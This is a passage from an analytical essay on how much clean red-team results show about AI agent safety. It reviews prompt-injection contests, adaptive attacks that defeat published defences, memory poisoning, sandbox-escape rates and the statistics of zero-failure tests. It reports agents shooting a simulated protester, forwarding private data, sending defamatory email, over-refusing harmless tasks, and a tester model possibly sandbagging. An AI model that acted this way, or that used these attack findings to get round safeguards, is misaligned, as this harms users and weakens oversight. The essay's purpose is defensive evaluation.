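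The control side can point to a more encouraging result in *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026), which put models in charge of a simulated delivery robot that had a gun among its tools. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking its way in 21 of 30 runs, but Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone. Restraint in text can evidently carry over to action, at least when the harm is as obvious as shooting a person. Fable's behaviour with the doll suggests that a company should be slow to assume the same about less obvious harms.

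### The layers that nobody tested

Refusal also makes it harder to find out whether the safeguards behind it work. In May 2026 the software company Red Hat published an experiment by Roy Belio to find out which of the company's platform safeguards would stop attacks on an agent. The agent ran on OpenClaw, the program used in *Agents of Chaos*. Belio's first difficulty was that Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused every attack prompt.

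This was a good result for the two models, but it didn't serve Belio's purpose. Nothing reached the platform, so the outcome would have been the same with excellent safeguards or with none. A 98% refusal rate would hardly have helped, because only about two of Belio's 91 prompts would have got through. Red Hat also couldn't simply trust the perfect score, because Opus 4.6 is the model behind Doug and Mira, and Mira had moved a file for a stranger who asked.

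Belio therefore switched to a model that refused nothing and ran the 91 prompts against three setups. The first had no safeguards. The second ran the agent's tools in a separate environment, away from its passwords and keys, and limited network access. The third added a classifier to screen incoming prompts.

| Aim of the attack | No safeguards | Separate environment and network limits | Classifier added |
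|---|---|---|---|
| Steal credentials | 50–67% succeeded | 0% | 0% |
| Take over the wider group of machines | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Escape the tool environment | 50% | 38% | 0% |
| Misuse the agent's tools | 17–40% | 20–38% | 17–50% |
| Corrupt the agent's memory or instructions | 25–67% | 17–25% | 33–50% |

The last row has the most valuable finding. No safeguard reliably stopped an attacker from planting lasting instructions in the agent's memory, because an agent is supposed to write to its memory and a malicious entry looks much like an ordinary one. With Opus 4.6 in place, Belio would have seen no successful attacks of this kind and could easily have missed this gap in its safeguards.

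The zeros also need care because each comes from very few trials. Belio divided 91 prompts among 15 kinds of attack, or about six each. The zero for credentials is more convincing than so few trials would suggest because it has a clear explanation, which is that the credentials were no longer where the tools ran. But people can also misjudge platform safeguards. Belio found that the network limits still let data out by one route until a correction closed it, and that the separate environment had resisted eight attempts to gain higher privileges only because of an unplanned side effect.

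*A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing safeguards separately as well as together, because a strong one may hide a weakness in another. It also notes that if a model and an external classifier catch and miss the same harms, there may be no benefit in having both. A company that tests only the whole system can't tell whether it has two working layers or one.

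### Usefulness, and the false email

People who consider refusal a control object to relying on protections outside the model because these make agents less useful, as Jarvis would be without permission to forward email. Permissions also don't account well for context. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) accepts least privilege as the right intuition, but says that it only restricts what an agent can do and doesn't verify that an action suits the task. It treats the model's alignment and outside authorisation as complementary. In Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, the researcher Pappas similarly says that robots need to recognise when circumstances make a reasonable request dangerous.

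Adding safeguards may reduce usefulness less than the objection suggests. *LEASH* (Huang, 2026) tested six models on 92 simulated and 13 physical robot tasks and found generally high rates of harm. Adding three gates, which review the task, each action and each irreversible step, reduced harm for all six models and largely preserved their ability to complete tasks. This is good evidence that safeguards can preserve usefulness, but weaker evidence that they work independently of the planner, because the gates also rely on an AI model looking at the scene and could overlook the same hazards.

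An outside check can also do more than block an action. The mechanism Li and Zhao propose can narrow the action or refer it to a person. Refusal can also get in the way of legitimate work, which Cloudflare's staff found the model turning down. Li and Zhao report that models trained to resist planted instructions failed at the first step of 47 to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the model without that training.

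The control side faces a stronger objection from harms that no outside check can recognise. Suppose the company lets its agent write to customers, and a stranger persuades it to tell them falsely, but politely and under its own name, that a product they own is dangerous. The sender is genuine and the recipients are permitted, so the mail server would let the message through. Only something that understands the email and knows the facts could recognise the harm. Li and Zhao allow for this case by listing as an open problem which harms fall to the model because they lie in its output. Something similar has already happened, when Ash sent a defamatory accusation to its whole mailing list.

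On the screen view, the company can't check whether the email is true, but it can limit how many customers a false one reaches. It could require a person to approve any message to more than ten customers. If 200 of the 10,000 harmful requests got past the agent, at most 2,000 false emails would go out, assuming one message per request. If the agent refused nothing, the maximum would be 100,000. A company that could tolerate 2,000 but not 100,000 would still be relying on refusal, and would need a failure rate it could defend. Otherwise it would have to lower the ten-customer threshold or have someone read the emails before they go out.

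## How much a handful of clean trials can show

A company that relies on an AI agent to refuse needs a defensible estimate of how often the agent fails to do so, and its evidence will often be a few tests in which nothing went wrong. According to an argument much older than language models, such tests can never show that a system has no faults.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *On the reliability of programs* that testing is a very effective way "to show the presence of bugs but never to show their absence". His example was a university computer that multiplied numbers 27 binary digits long. There are 2^54 such multiplications and the machine could do 2^14 a second, so trying each one once would take about 30,000 years. Any practical test would cover a negligible fraction of them and could miss whole classes of important cases.

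An agent that reads email is harder to test than the multiplier because it has far more possible inputs and may answer the same message differently on different days. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, a commentary on Dijkstra's remark, notes that testers can prove a function correct by trying every input if the set of inputs is finite. That exception doesn't help with a system whose replies vary by chance.

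Dijkstra thought testing inadequate as long as the tester treats the mechanism as a black box. He wanted programmers to write programs whose structure they could reason about, so that a few test cases would stand for all the others. Nobody can yet reason about a large language model in that way, so his objection applies fully to agents. But he was objecting to claims that a program is correct in every case. The company with the mailbox wants to know how often its agent gives way, and tests do provide evidence about that.

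### When a missing failure counts as evidence

In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, the philosopher Mayo (2018) offers a standard for when passing a test counts as evidence for a claim. A claim is severely tested to the extent that it has passed a test that probably would have found flaws if there were any. If the method had little or no chance of finding a flaw, Mayo calls the result "bad evidence, no test".

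One of her examples is a Duke University model for predicting how cancer patients would respond to chemotherapy. According to a whistleblower, the developers had removed over half of the original samples and kept those that fitted the model best. Researchers elsewhere who kept the test data separate found that the model's predictions were no better than chance. Doug and Mira's check on their owner's identity was also circular, so it couldn't have exposed a thief.

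Absence of evidence can be evidence of absence. If an unsafe agent is more likely than a safe one to fail a test, a clean result is more likely from the safe agent, and so is at least some evidence of safety, though it may be very weak. For example, finding no forged emails in an agent's sent folder is good evidence that it sent none if it can't delete anything from the folder, but poor evidence if it can.

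In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer objects that scientists who study the deep past appeal to missing evidence even when they had little chance of finding any. Brewer thinks this is justified because it gives them a framework for investigating related hypotheses. A tester could likewise treat a clean result as a reason to check whether the attack reached the agent or whether the agent's tools were working. These checks are useful, but they don't give the company a failure rate.

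### From zero failures to an upper bound

Suppose an agent gives way to a proportion p of attempts of some kind, and the attempts are independent. It resists one attempt with probability 1 − p, and n attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to find the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time, and to treat it as an upper bound:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

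For 14 attempts without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 19%, because an agent with a higher rate would pass all 14 less than 1 time in 20. The bound is not an estimate of the rate, which could be zero or, for example, 5%. An agent that fails 5% of the time would still pass all 14 attempts about half the time.

For longer runs, the bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, when p is small, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" for physicians in 1983, in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it for more than 30 cases and advise surgeons to remember it when they read of complication rates of zero. At this standard, a surgeon who has performed an operation 50 times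 without a disaster can rule out only a disaster rate above 6%.

The table applies the exact formula to some of the clean results from earlier tests, and to a larger test of 297 scenarios.

| Clean result | Trials | Upper bound on the failure rate, if trials are independent |
|---|---|---|
| One campaign | 1 | 95% |
| Each zero in Red Hat's experiment | about 6 | 39% |
| Ash and the malicious notice | 14 | 19% |
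| Claude Fable 5.1 and the doll | 20 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5 in browser scenarios | 129 | 2.3% |
| A test of 297 scenarios | 297 | 1.0% |

Each bound covers only the kind of attempt the testers made. The 14% for Fable, for example, doesn't apply to the hazardous tasks it never refused.

Independence is a bigger problem for the 14 variations, because one researcher tried them all on one agent. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an expert who sends a hundred probes, choosing each based on the result of the last, has run one trial. The unit to count is then the campaign, the whole connected series of attempts. A second trial means repeating the whole procedure with a different tester or a new random seed and nothing carried over. If the 14 variations were one campaign, n is 1 and the bound is 95%.

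The 19% bound applies to a single variation and the 95% bound to a whole campaign, so the two are closer than they look. An agent that gave way independently to 19% of variations would give way at least once in 95% of campaigns of 14 variations. So even on the generous assumption of independence, the company can't rule out that the next equally persistent stranger will probably succeed. The 19% bound is useful only for people who try once and leave. The company would need 59 clean campaigns to bring the bound per campaign down to 5%.

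Another problem with upper bounds is that combining them compounds their pessimism, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. Suppose the company has two independent barriers, each with no failures in 100 trials. The 95% upper bound on each barrier's failure rate is about 3%, and multiplying the two bounds gives a joint failure rate of about 1 in 1,100. If every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand, the company can be about 99% confident that the true joint rate is lower.

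Comparing one agent's upper bound with another's observed rate can be misleading. An agent with no failures in 100 trials has an upper bound of 3%, while one with a single failure in 100 has an observed rate of 1%. A manager who compared those two numbers would choose the agent that failed. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends carrying the full range of plausible rates through the calculation, and using whatever else people know about the risk, because "it is better to be candid than conservative". This seems right for a risk calculation that multiplies several layers.

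### How far a clean result should shift an opinion

An upper bound is the highest failure rate that a test leaves plausible. Kaur measures how much the test should change anyone's mind with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the system is unsafe divided by its probability if the system is safe. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio of 0.1 cuts the odds that the system is unsafe to a tenth of what they were.

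Kaur compares an unsafe model, which fails at rate p, with a safer one that fails at half that rate, because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. For n independent trials without a failure:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the unsafe model fails once in 1,000 prompts and the safer one once in 2,000, the unsafe model is 0.77 times as likely as the safer one to produce a clean result on all 520. For someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand, a clean result should lower the probability of having the unsafe model only from 50% to 44%.

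If the unsafe model fails on 1 in 100 prompts and the safer model on 1 in 200, 520 prompts without a failure are only 0.07 times as likely to come from the unsafe model as from the safer one. That result lowers the chance that the tested model is the unsafe one from 50% to 7%. The unsafe model would be expected to fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a clean result from it would be surprising. If it failed on only 1 in 10,000 prompts, it would get through about 95% of such tests without a failure. A clean result would then be expected from either model and would barely help to tell them apart.

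The number of trials needed therefore grows in proportion as the harm gets rarer. Kaur's figures for a clean test are:

| What the clean test should achieve | Unsafe model fails 1 in 100 | Unsafe model fails 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the model is unsafe | 138 trials | 13,862 trials |
| Leave an unsafe model less than a 5% chance of a clean sheet | 299 | 29,956 |
| Cut the odds to a tenth | 458 | 46,049 |
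| Cut the odds to a hundredth | 915 | 92,097 |

A test of 297 scenarios falls two short of the number in the second row. The last row shows what a regulator would need if they started with even odds that the model is unsafe and considered deploying an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. Kaur derives the standard of evidence from those two judgements, dividing 1 by the product of the starting odds and the ratio of how bad the two mistakes are. People who disagree about that ratio will therefore disagree about whether the same clean test is good enough.

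Kaur proves two theorems from this formula. For any limit on the number of trials, there is a failure rate above which some clean test within that limit meets the chosen standard, and below which none does. With a limit of 100,000 trials and the modest aim of halving the odds, that rate is about 1.4 failures in 100,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular harm is rarer than that, but recommends that for any harm that is, people stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

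The way testers score failures can determine whether a handful of clean trials reveals much about a harm. If the company counts every forged email the agent drafts, not just those it sends, failures become more frequent and a clean record becomes more informative. But that record is then evidence about drafting, and the company would have to explain how drafting relates to sending.

Kaur's comparison between a rate and half that rate also requires many trials. A company may only want to know whether its agent fails once in 100 attempts or once in 10,000. To cut the odds of the higher rate to a tenth of their starting value, it would need about 230 clean trials instead of 458. The choice of comparison can halve the number of trials needed, but it doesn't change how that number grows as harms get rarer.

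### A clean sheet against one failure

Kaur also works out when a set of trials with no failures is stronger evidence than a single failure. For rare harms, the single failure is stronger. The table converts Kaur's results for 520 prompts into the chance that the model is the unsafe one, assuming that chance was 50% before testing.

| Failure rate of the unsafe model | After no failures | After one failure |
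|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7% | 13% |
| 1 in 200 | 21% | 35% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 44% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 49% | 66% |
| 1 in 100,000 | just under 50% | 67% |

A clean result and a failure shift the odds equally when the harm occurs at a rate of about 0.69/n, where n is the number of prompts. For 520 prompts, that is about 1 in 750. At higher rates, the clean result shifts the odds more. A larger test lowers this threshold, so a clean result becomes worth citing for rarer harms.

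This corollary is correct, but it is much less reassuring than the headline suggests. Kaur notes that at a rate of 1 in 100, a clean run carries 1.4 times the evidence of one failure. But at that rate, shown in the first row of the table, both results make the model look safer, because an unsafe model would be expected to fail five times in 520 trials. Kaur acknowledges that a single failure counts in the model's favour above twice the crossing rate, or about 1 in 375 here. A clean run therefore outweighs a failure that counts against the model only when the rate is between 1 in 750 and 1 in 375.

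Kaur's crossing point concerns how often an agent fails, so it also doesn't apply to the claim that an agent *never* does something. As Shapira and colleagues point out, one reproducible failure is enough to refute that claim, and no number of clean trials proves it. A company that wants to cite its clean tests should instead make a claim about how often its agent fails.

### Telling safe models from unsafe ones

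The failure rate in these formulas depends on the tester as well as the model, since a skilled attacker will make a model misbehave more often than a fixed list of prompts will. Kaur therefore replaces the two failure rates with the rates at which the testing procedure elicits the harm from an unsafe model and from an acceptable one.

If a team's campaigns break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failed campaign has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, which cuts the odds that the model is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. A fixed benchmark that draws out harm once in 1,000 prompts from an unsafe model and once in 2,000 from an acceptable one would need about 4,400 prompts, all without harm, to lower the odds as much.

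A second team might break 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones. Each failed campaign by this team multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 0.1/0.15, or two-thirds. Five failed campaigns reduce the odds to a little under a seventh of their starting value, which is still weaker evidence than one failed campaign by the first team. If a team broke 90% of both kinds, its failure would be no evidence, because it would be equally likely with either.

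All of these teams could advertise a 90% success rate against unsafe models, so a company choosing testers should also ask how often they break models that are good enough to deploy. The same question applies to the contest-derived benchmark whose attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time on every agent. Without knowing how often those attacks would break an acceptable agent, nobody can judge how much credit a new agent deserves for resisting them.

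Kaur's percentages are illustrations, not measurements of real teams. Testers can estimate the first rate by trying their procedure on a model they know misbehaves. The second is harder to estimate because they would need a model they already had good reason to consider acceptable. If they can only put an upper limit on the second rate, they can use that limit to get a cautious answer.

Fixed prompts also tend to resemble one another, because their authors write them from a limited number of templates. If an agent refuses one version of a request, it will probably refuse a close paraphrase, so the paraphrase adds little. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

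effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results within a family. With 25 prompts to a family and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective sample size is about 29% of the number of prompts. The 297 scenarios would then count as about 87, and the upper bound would rise from 1% to roughly 3.4%. Kaur cautions that using an effective size in the formula for independent trials gives only an approximation, and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly. For Ash's 14 variations, a correlation of 0.5 would leave an effective sample of about two.

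Repeated answers to the same prompt raise a similar problem. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, which recorded problem responses on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but four is the number of prompts with problem responses, not the number of bad answers. On one of those prompts, about half the answers were bad. A reader can therefore estimate how many prompts cause trouble but not how often the answers are bad, which is what affects users.

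### A million runs

A model that fails once in 1,000 independent runs has a 99% chance of completing 14 trials without a failure, a 74% chance for 297 trials and a 59% chance for 520. In a million runs, it will fail about 1,000 times. That may be acceptable if the failures are clumsy replies, but not if they are forged emails.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to get more information from a small test by replacing the yes-or-no result with a probability. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model refuses on one try may still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000. If 100 queries all have that probability, a tester who tries each of them once has a 90% chance of seeing no failure. Sampling each query thousands of times would show that none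 of them is safe.

Jones and colleagues found that the elicitation probabilities of the riskiest queries, which matter most, grow predictably as the number of queries rises. They convert each probability P to a score, −log(−log P), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare such a score is. The points lie close to a straight line, and extending it lets the researchers use 1,000 queries to estimate how dangerous the worst query in 100,000 will be.

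The tests of the method used requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, put to two Claude models of the time and their base versions. Forecasts of the risk among 90,000 queries, made from only 900, were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. In a broader set of tests on the single worst query, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% underestimated the risk. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a plain count of zero failures would have given only an upper bound, not a forecast.

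Kaur's theorems don't rule this out, because they apply only to tests that record nothing more than whether each trial failed. Sending each of the 14 variations to fresh copies of Ash a hundred times would also have improved the evidence, by showing whether the agent's refusals were reliable or lucky. In another case, Ash refused roughly half the time and then complied.

The method assumes that test queries come from the same source as those the model will receive in use, and that senders don't adapt to the model's answers. These assumptions limit its use for a mailbox. It might suit a large volume of automated spam, but it would show little about the risk from a stranger who rewords a request after each refusal.

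### What failure-free running time can establish

Engineers faced the same problem with the software in aircraft and nuclear plants. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered a program that has run for some time without failing, and asked how long it is likely to continue. They assumed a constant failure rate and an observer with no particular opinion about what the rate is. The probability of surviving a further t hours after t₀ hours without failure is then:

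t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The program therefore has a 50% chance of running for as long again as it already has. If the company pilots its agent for a month and sees no forged email, this formula gives a 50% chance that the second month will also be clean, and a 1 in 12 chance that the next eleven months will all be clean.

Very high standards of reliability are impractical to verify by testing alone. Civil aviation aims at fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. To conclude that a program has an even chance of running another billion hours without failure, an observer who relied only on tests would need to have already seen it run that long without failure, which would take about 114,000 years.

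Littlewood and Strigini concede that such an ignorant observer is unrealistic, since people usually know something about how a program was made. But to give a program an even chance of lasting a million hours after seeing it run for a thousand, someone must have given it almost an even chance before the test began (46% in their example), so the test contributed very little. People who count refusal as a control can bring in other evidence, such as how the developer trained the model, but that evidence must then support most of the claim by itself.

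A developer's record with earlier models is one possible source of evidence. If each new model has the same unknown chance of meeting the standard, and the last four all met it, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next one a 5 in 6 chance of doing so. This is encouraging but well short of proof, and the estimate assumes that the new model resembles the old ones in the respects that matter.

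Engineers also rely on safety margins, but these transfer badly to software. A bridge that holds twice the expected load will hold the expected load. Software has no comparable measure of stress, because it fails under particular combinations of events. Jarvis refused a direct request for a Social Security number and then forwarded the email that contained it, so an agent that refuses under apparently greater pressure may still comply under less.

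Littlewood and Strigini argue that after engineers fix a fault, the only way to be confident they haven't introduced another seems to be to run the program for a long time again. A company whose provider replaces the model every few months may never build up a long record for any version.

One remedy they discuss is to design the surroundings so that nobody needs the software to be extremely reliable. British nuclear guidelines of the time did not allow anyone to assume a failure probability better than 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software, however good its record. For the mailbox, the company would need 299 independent clean campaigns to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 100 campaigns, which is expensive but possible. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take nearly 30,000, and the company would do better to spend the money on a mail server that rejects forged senders.

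## Whether more effort would have succeeded

The company would learn little from even 299 clean campaigns if none of its testers was capable of breaking the agent. A report of a null result therefore needs to describe the elicitation effort, meaning the time, skill, number of attempts, access and tools that went into trying to produce the misbehaviour. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the agent resisted serious attacks or never faced any.

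Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his OpenClaw agent and try to make it leak a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, all of which failed. Like Doug and Mira, the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6. It had a few lines of rules against revealing credentials or running commands from emails. If the attempts were independent, they would put an upper bound of 0.05% on the success rate per attempt.

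The 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, an average of three each. The result is good evidence that the agent can resist strangers who send a few emails and give up, but much weaker evidence about anyone who keeps trying. Willison takes the result as a sign that developers' training is working, but still advises against deploying an agent where a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

### What effort consists of

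*Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of a defence against planted instructions, reports that seven expert testers from a specialist company spent 144 hours (about 20 each) and about $20,000. They chose the task and the goal, edited their text freely, and could see the agent's responses and tool calls. They submitted 2,894 strategies, of which 386 worked against at least one model, at roughly $50 per success. If they had found nothing, a company could have compared their effort with what it expects from attackers who email it.

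Whether a test finds failures can depend on how much access the attacker has to the target model. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind built an automated attacker from 16 AI agents that share notes as they work. They ran it on 100 simulated scenarios in which the target model uses tools to do a job for a user, and the attacker plants text in a tool's output to make the model call an unrelated tool. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker and 150 attempts per scenario, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios when the attacker couldn't see its reasoning, but in only 92 when it could.

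### Two public contests

Prize contests attract more effort than most companies could pay for. Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran one from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with $171,800 in prizes. Entrants attacked agents with simulated tools, without knowing which model ran each agent. Automated judges scored the attempts, and experts at the institute handled appeals. The contest produced the 1.8 million attacks on 22 models reported in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. Gray Swan (2025) counts 62,000 successes across 44 harmful behaviours.

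*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that the almost 2,000 entrants eventually made every model misbehave in all 44 ways tested. The most robust model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning, failed in 1.47% of conversations, and the least robust, Llama 3.3 70B, in 6.49%. At a rate of 1.47%, a tester who made 20 independent attempts would have had a 74% chance of seeing no failure, and could then have reported a null result for a model that more effort had made fail.

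The entrants varied greatly in skill. The top five tied at 924 unique breaks each. Since 924 is 21 times 44, they had probably run out of things to break on nearly all the models. A company that hired one of those five would have learned far more than if it had hired an average entrant for the same amount of time.

The second contest tested agent hijacking (indirect prompt injection), and CAISI, the AI centre at NIST, helped to analyse it. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports over 250,000 attempts by more than 400 people on 13 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact figures as 271,588 attempts by 464 people, with 8,648 successes (3.2%).

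Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 0.5%. Entrants broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, while they broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Every attempt on Opus 4.5 failed in the other 24 scenarios, in a contest where it faced an average of more than 300 attempts per scenario. This is much better evidence than Ash's 14 refusals, and the contest's design makes clear what it is evidence of.

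The attackers had an advantage over most real attackers because they could read the earlier conversation and knew the exact action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their attack success rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn. But the attackers could not follow up on the agent's reply, so the bound doesn't cover attackers who exchange several messages with the agent, and stronger attackers could also exceed it.

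The official success rates also understate how often the agents took harmful actions, because an attack counted only if the agent also kept quiet about the action in its final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official rate of 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, only 24% of harmful actions were also concealed, which implies that it took them in about 2% of attempts. A forged email does its damage whether or not the agent mentions it afterwards, so a company assessing Opus 4.5 should use the 2% figure.

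A few people also strongly influenced what the contest found. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of attack that worked in several scenarios with minor changes, and four of the five each came from a single person. The most general family worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. Without the person who devised it, the contest would still have had 463 participants but might have missed it.

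Newer models do much better on tests of this kind. Kurakin and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of attacks carried over from the hijacking contest succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. *LivePI*, a benchmark that delivers planted instructions through realistic channels such as email, found higher success rates: 10.7% to 29.6% across five recent models, and 100% for attacks that arrived in a group chat.

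### From one attempt to fifty

A low rate per attempt can still mean a high risk over a campaign. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate on Gray Swan's chemical-weapons benchmark was 1.4% per attempt. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.014)^50 = 0.51

An attacker willing to make 50 attempts would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once, and one willing to make 100 would have about a 75% chance.

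Real attempts are not independent, so the calculation can be too high or too low. Developers' figures for repeated attempts show how much too high it can be. The table uses Anthropic's results, quoted in Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), and Gray Swan's results for an older model, from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

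| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Success if attempts were independent | Success measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

The measured rates are lower in every row, probably because some targets are much harder than others. Suppose an agent has ten tasks, and attacks succeed 14% of the time on one and never on the other nine, so the average is 1.4%. Fifty attempts will almost certainly break the weak task but can't break the others. An attacker who picks a task at random and tries 50 times will therefore succeed about 10% of the time, not the 51% expected if every task had a 1.4% success rate. An attacker who wants to forge a sender will still almost certainly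 succeed within 50 attempts if that is the weak task.

However, more effort is more likely to succeed when the attacker learns from earlier attempts. Kurakin and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon attack Gemini 3.8 Flash, starting with an empty store of strategies. The target resisted in 35% of scenarios when the store stayed empty, but in only 5% when the attacker could save what had worked and use it on later scenarios. The same thing happened on a small scale in case 10, where Ash eventually complied after a researcher used its refusals as a guide to rewording.

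The strongest attacker also seems to have become more effective as it went on. Gemini 4 Argon, attacked by a copy of itself, resisted in 87% of scenarios through 150 attempts. If the attacker's success rate had stayed constant, Argon would have resisted in 74% of scenarios through all 320 attempts, but it resisted in 66%. Chance could explain some of that gap, since there were 100 scenarios. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, a constant rate fits the results almost exactly.

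Once someone has found a successful attack, the earlier success rate per attempt no longer applies to anyone who has a copy of it. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models that the attacks had originally worked on, at least half worked again. An attacker who obtained someone else's successful message could therefore raise their chance of success against Opus 4.5 from 1 in 200 to 1 in 2.

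Nothing in either contest suggests that testers had exhausted the possible attacks. In the hijacking contest, the number of successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts until the end. Some of those successes reused earlier ideas, so not all of them revealed new weaknesses. Still, if the organisers had extended the contest by a week, successes would probably have continued at about the same rate.

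### Defences that failed a second test

The best evidence that a null result can be due to weak testing comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which retested 12 published defences against planted instructions and harmful requests. The developers of most of them had reported attack success rates near zero after testing with either a fixed list of known attacks or automated attacks with a small computing budget. Attacks that adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

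| Defence | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Two methods that help the model tell the user's task from planted text | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| A model trained to resist planted instructions | 2% | 96% |

Four programs that screen text for attacks did little better. Adaptive attacks got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time. Another defence relied on a secret check. Attackers succeeded 76% of the time when they knew nothing about the check and 95% of the time when they knew how it worked, so secrecy gave only modest protection.

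These numbers are not estimates of what an ordinary attacker would achieve. Nasr and colleagues picked the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence and gave it ample computing power. They wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, and say they were not studying how hard it was to break. But the developers' near-zero figures were no better as estimates, because they came from fixed lists of attacks that were already known when the developers built the defences.

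Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. *PISmith* (2026), which trains an attacking model by trial and error, tested eight defences and found that none could resist adaptive attacks while remaining fully useful on ordinary tasks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups meant to keep secrets. The attacker revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. With their default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 leaked all their secrets within ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer but also leaked them all.

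The only defence that held was a filter in ordinary program code that checked each response before it reached the user. It leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This is also a null result, and the attacks were not independent, so the simple upper bound of 0.02% on the leak rate is too optimistic. The result is more believable because ordinary code doesn't follow instructions in the text it checks. People who treat refusal as a screen can fairly cite this experiment, though such a filter works only when someone can specify in advance what must not be leaked.

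*AutoPI* (2026) points out that even a test that is highly adaptive within the techniques it uses can overstate an agent's robustness if it leaves a technique out. A company should therefore ask which kinds of attack the testers tried, as well as how long they tried. Any set of attacks will go out of date as attackers change their methods, which is why CAISI wants security tests to keep changing too.

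### Weak and unwilling testers

Companies increasingly use language models as testers, and a model trained to refuse harmful requests may refuse to attack. Automated testers usually both work out why an attack failed and write the next one. Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026) separated these two jobs in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, and found that the target model was good at explaining why attacks on it failed. When it did this and a separate session of the same model wrote the next attack, 63.2% of attacks succeeded. When the target had to write the next attack itself, 46.2% succeeded, and the share of tasks on which the model refused to help rose from 13.9% to 47.8%.

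The agent being tested was no safer in the second arrangement. If the company had used that arrangement, some of the agent's apparent safety would have come from the tester's refusals rather than its own. A log that recorded only whether an attack succeeded would not show which of them had refused.

Counting the tester's refusals would help, but it wouldn't reveal every drop in performance. GPT-5.1 refused to write attacks on 84.0% of tasks when it ran on OpenClaw, but on only 3.6% with OpenAI's own agent software. Its attacks still got worse on OpenAI's software, where success at direct misuse fell from 85.5% to 60.6%. Kang and colleagues say this is consistent with sandbagging, in which a model underperforms without refusing, but they don't claim to know why it happened.

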